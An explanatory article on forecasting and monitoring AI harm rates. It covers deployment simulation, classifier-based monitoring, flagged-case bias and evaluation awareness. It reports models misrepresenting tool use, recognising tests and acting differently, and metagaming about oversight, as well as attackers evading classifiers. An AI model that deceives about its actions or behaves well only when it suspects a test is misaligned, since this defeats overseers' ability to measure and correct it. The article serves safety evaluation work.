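Failure rates are bound to be higher on the challenging prompts, which OpenAI selected because earlier models had failed on them. But the order of the categories also changes, so no single conversion factor can turn the first column into the second. Failures involving violence were 2.5 times as common as those involving sexual content on the challenging prompts, but an eighth as common in real use. In two categories, the model passed every challenging prompt and still failed with real users.

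### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's alternative is deployment simulation, which has the new model answer messages that users sent to an older one:

1. The developer removes identifying details from recent conversations and draws user messages from them at random. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit looks through the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
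4. A judge with fixed instructions marks the responses for each category of misbehaviour. The share it marks is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, the same judge marks a sample of the new model's real responses, and the developer compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases, with 20 categories of misbehaviour. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, based on conversations with GPT-5.2. All figures are per 100,000 responses.

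| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for this behaviour was the worst of the 20, too low by a factor of 21 and wrong about the direction of change.

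The method was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt.

The simulation did less well against a forecast of no change. Under the preregistered scoring rule, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than repeating GPT-5.2's rates. It was more accurate than that baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change that much.

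Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the categories differ so much in frequency that any sensible forecast would score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

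The direction of the errors also matters to a safety tester. The forecasts were too low in eight of the 11 categories of disallowed content and too high in two.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Forecasts can fail because people send the new model different messages or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages that people sent it after release. They found that the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had matched real conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the mismatch arose mainly because the software that generated the responses differed from the production system, and they have since fixed this.

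Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return, and an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. In a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the session, records of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. When the imitating model lacked this extra material, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had all of it, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would give. A more capable model might still notice a difference.

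The forecasts also depend on the judge. The same judge marks both the simulated and the real responses, so if it misses half of the harm in both, both rates will be half of what they should be, and the forecast can still match the measured rate perfectly. Checking the forecast against real use therefore doesn't replace human labels.

The method's main weakness for adversarial testing is that it replays only one response, so it can't show what an attacker would try next if the new model refused. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting rates across ordinary traffic, where determined attackers are presumably rare.

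The study also left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, and chats from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning serious misuse may well prefer to use the model in one of these ways.

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic, and were correct about which of two models would do better 64% of the time. Outside testers also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. For categories such as deception, where the judge normally sees that reasoning, withholding it increased the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

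Rare harms are still expensive to measure this way. At the Sol and Luna prices used earlier, 700,000 short responses and verdicts would cost about $6,400, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably still not appear. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

### Cases that users flag

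Another way to bring real use into testing is to run a new model on conversations that users have flagged as bad. This can reveal problems the developer hadn't thought of, but it distorts estimates of how common they are, because people mostly flag responses they didn't want.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with fraud and get it, and the model insults 1,000 others. If one in 1,000 of the first group and one in ten of the second flag the response, the test will contain one case of fraud and 100 insults. Weighting can't correct this, because the developer doesn't know how likely people are to flag each kind of harm. Attackers who succeed have no reason to report it, so flagged cases are particularly poor evidence about deliberate misuse.

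The cases also come from the old model's failures, so they favour the new model, just as benchmarks of past failures do. A developer can use them to check whether it has fixed a known problem, but not to estimate a harm rate.

### Monitoring after release

After release, a developer can estimate the harm rate directly from the model's traffic. A classifier flags suspicious responses, and people review a random sample of them. They must also review a random sample of unflagged responses to estimate how much harm the classifier misses.

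Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 out of a million responses. Raters review 500 of the flagged responses and find 200 harmful, which implies about 4,000 harmful responses among all those flagged. They also review 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged responses and find one harmful, which implies about 990 more. The estimated harm rate is (4,000 + 990)/1,000,000, or about 0.5%. The estimate of 990 is very uncertain, because finding one harmful response in 1,000 is consistent with anything from about 25 to 5,500 harmful responses among those unflagged. Neyman allocation divides the labels between the two groups more efficiently.

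A developer who reviewed only the flags would report 0.4%. Even if that figure is close to the true rate, the error can grow without anyone noticing. If attackers find a wording that gets past the classifier, the number of flags, and with it the reported rate, may fall while the amount of harm rises.

An audit of real traffic can also put an upper bound on how common an undiscovered kind of misbehaviour is. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues audited a sample of about 700,000 responses. They assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. The audit found none, which under these assumptions rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind more common than about one response in 35,000. The first assumption is strong, and the only evidence for it is a retrospective test in which the same approach would have caught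 calculator hacking before release.

Rates also change after release. In the median category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from users and some from the system, because OpenAI changes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and other settings during deployment. A rate from the first two weeks may not hold for the following months.

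Monitoring is nevertheless the only one of these methods that includes people's reactions to the new model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks led to failures that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. Monitoring can measure harm only after it occurs, so developers start with internal or limited use.

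### When a model recognizes a test

Test prompts differ from real ones. A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). It is easy to confuse whether a model can recognize a test, whether it mentions this in its reasoning, and whether it then behaves differently.

Williams and colleagues measured the first two for GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model read each transcript and decide whether it came from a test, and they searched the original reasoning for statements that this was a test of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also searched for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the response will be overseen or judged.

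| | Real use | Simulated deployment | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript identified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The tests for cheating show why a model's stated suspicions are a poor measure of its awareness of being tested. GPT-5.2 could identify every transcript as a test when asked, but mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of its own attempts. It may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have recognized the test without saying so. Replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real use, which is a strong argument for deployment simulation.

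Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also examines whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, had found that Muse Spark showed more evaluation awareness than any other model it had tested. Meta then used a classifier to look for this suspicion in the model's reasoning on alignment tests. The classifier found it in an average of 17.6% of attempts on public tests and 1.0% on Meta's internal ones. The rate was about 36% on each of two versions of one public test, DeceptionBench, and averaged 8.6% on the other four public tests. Meta suggests that the model may have read about the public tests during training, or that the internal tests may have seemed more realistic.

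Meta compared the attempts in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't, and found statistically significant differences on three tests. The largest was on AbstentionBench, which includes questions that a model should decline to answer because it lacks the necessary information. Muse Spark correctly declined in more than 80% of the attempts in which it voiced suspicion and about 57% of the others. But it voiced suspicion in only 8.5% of attempts, so even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it would have raised the overall score by a little over two percentage points.

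As Meta acknowledges, the comparison can't establish the cause. A question that is obviously a trap could make a model both suspicious and careful. The two-point figure also leaves out any effect of unstated suspicion. A better experiment would randomly vary how realistic the same task looks and compare the model's behaviour across versions.

A model that recognises it is being tested doesn't always look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar cases from real coding sessions. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

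The models' behaviour seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed they were being tested. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen warn that the test cases match real ones only approximately. Still, given this result, testers can't assume the true harm rate is higher than the measured one.

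The problem is likely to grow. According to Infobae, OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, and that a setting realistic enough for one generation may look artificial to the next. Models can even recognise replayed conversations as tests if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which he describes as already highly aware, sometimes without saying so. Developers therefore need to check how realistic their tests are with each new model.

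### Why more tests don't remove the bias

Suppose a model has a harm rate of 1% in real use. It recognizes 60% of tests, and its harm rate in those is 0.1%. The expected harm rate across all tests is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 0.1% = 0.46%. A tester who sees five harmful responses in 1,000 tests gets a 95% interval of about 0.16% to 1.16%, which includes the true rate. With 100,000 tests, the interval shrinks to about 0.42% to 0.50%, which excludes it.

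The tester could correct the estimate if they knew how often the model recognized the test and how that changed its behaviour. But the model's output may mention suspicion of a test in only some of those cases, and measuring the change requires a reliable estimate of behaviour in real use, which the test was supposed to provide.

Combining different tests may not help either. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it thinks it is being tested. Everything the tester observes then passes through that strategy, which limits how much all the tests together can reveal. In the extreme case, an unsafe model that recognizes every test and always behaves well gives the same results as a safe one, so no number of clean results can tell the two apart.

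### Attacks the surrogate has never seen

Active testing could widen the gap between test results and behaviour in deployment, because a surrogate model trained on old attacks may direct labelling away from new ones. This inference is based on how the method works, not on experiments.

Suppose a new attack makes up 1% of this month's prompts and succeeds half the time, adding 0.5 percentage points to the harm rate. A random sample of 200 prompts would include about two examples of it. If the surrogate fails to detect the attack and makes those prompts a tenth as likely to be chosen, a sample of the same size would include none about 82% of the time, and the estimate would then miss the whole 0.5 points. If the developer collected the pool before the attack appeared, no sample from it can include the attack, and the weights can't correct for that even on average.

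A tester can guard against this by labelling some recent traffic chosen at random, without using the surrogate. If 300 such labels reveal no harm that the surrogate would have missed, the tester can be 95% confident that such harm occurs in at most about 1% of responses. In the running example, Neyman allocation needed only 200 labels for the whole estimate, so adding 300 to check for new attacks could more than double the total.
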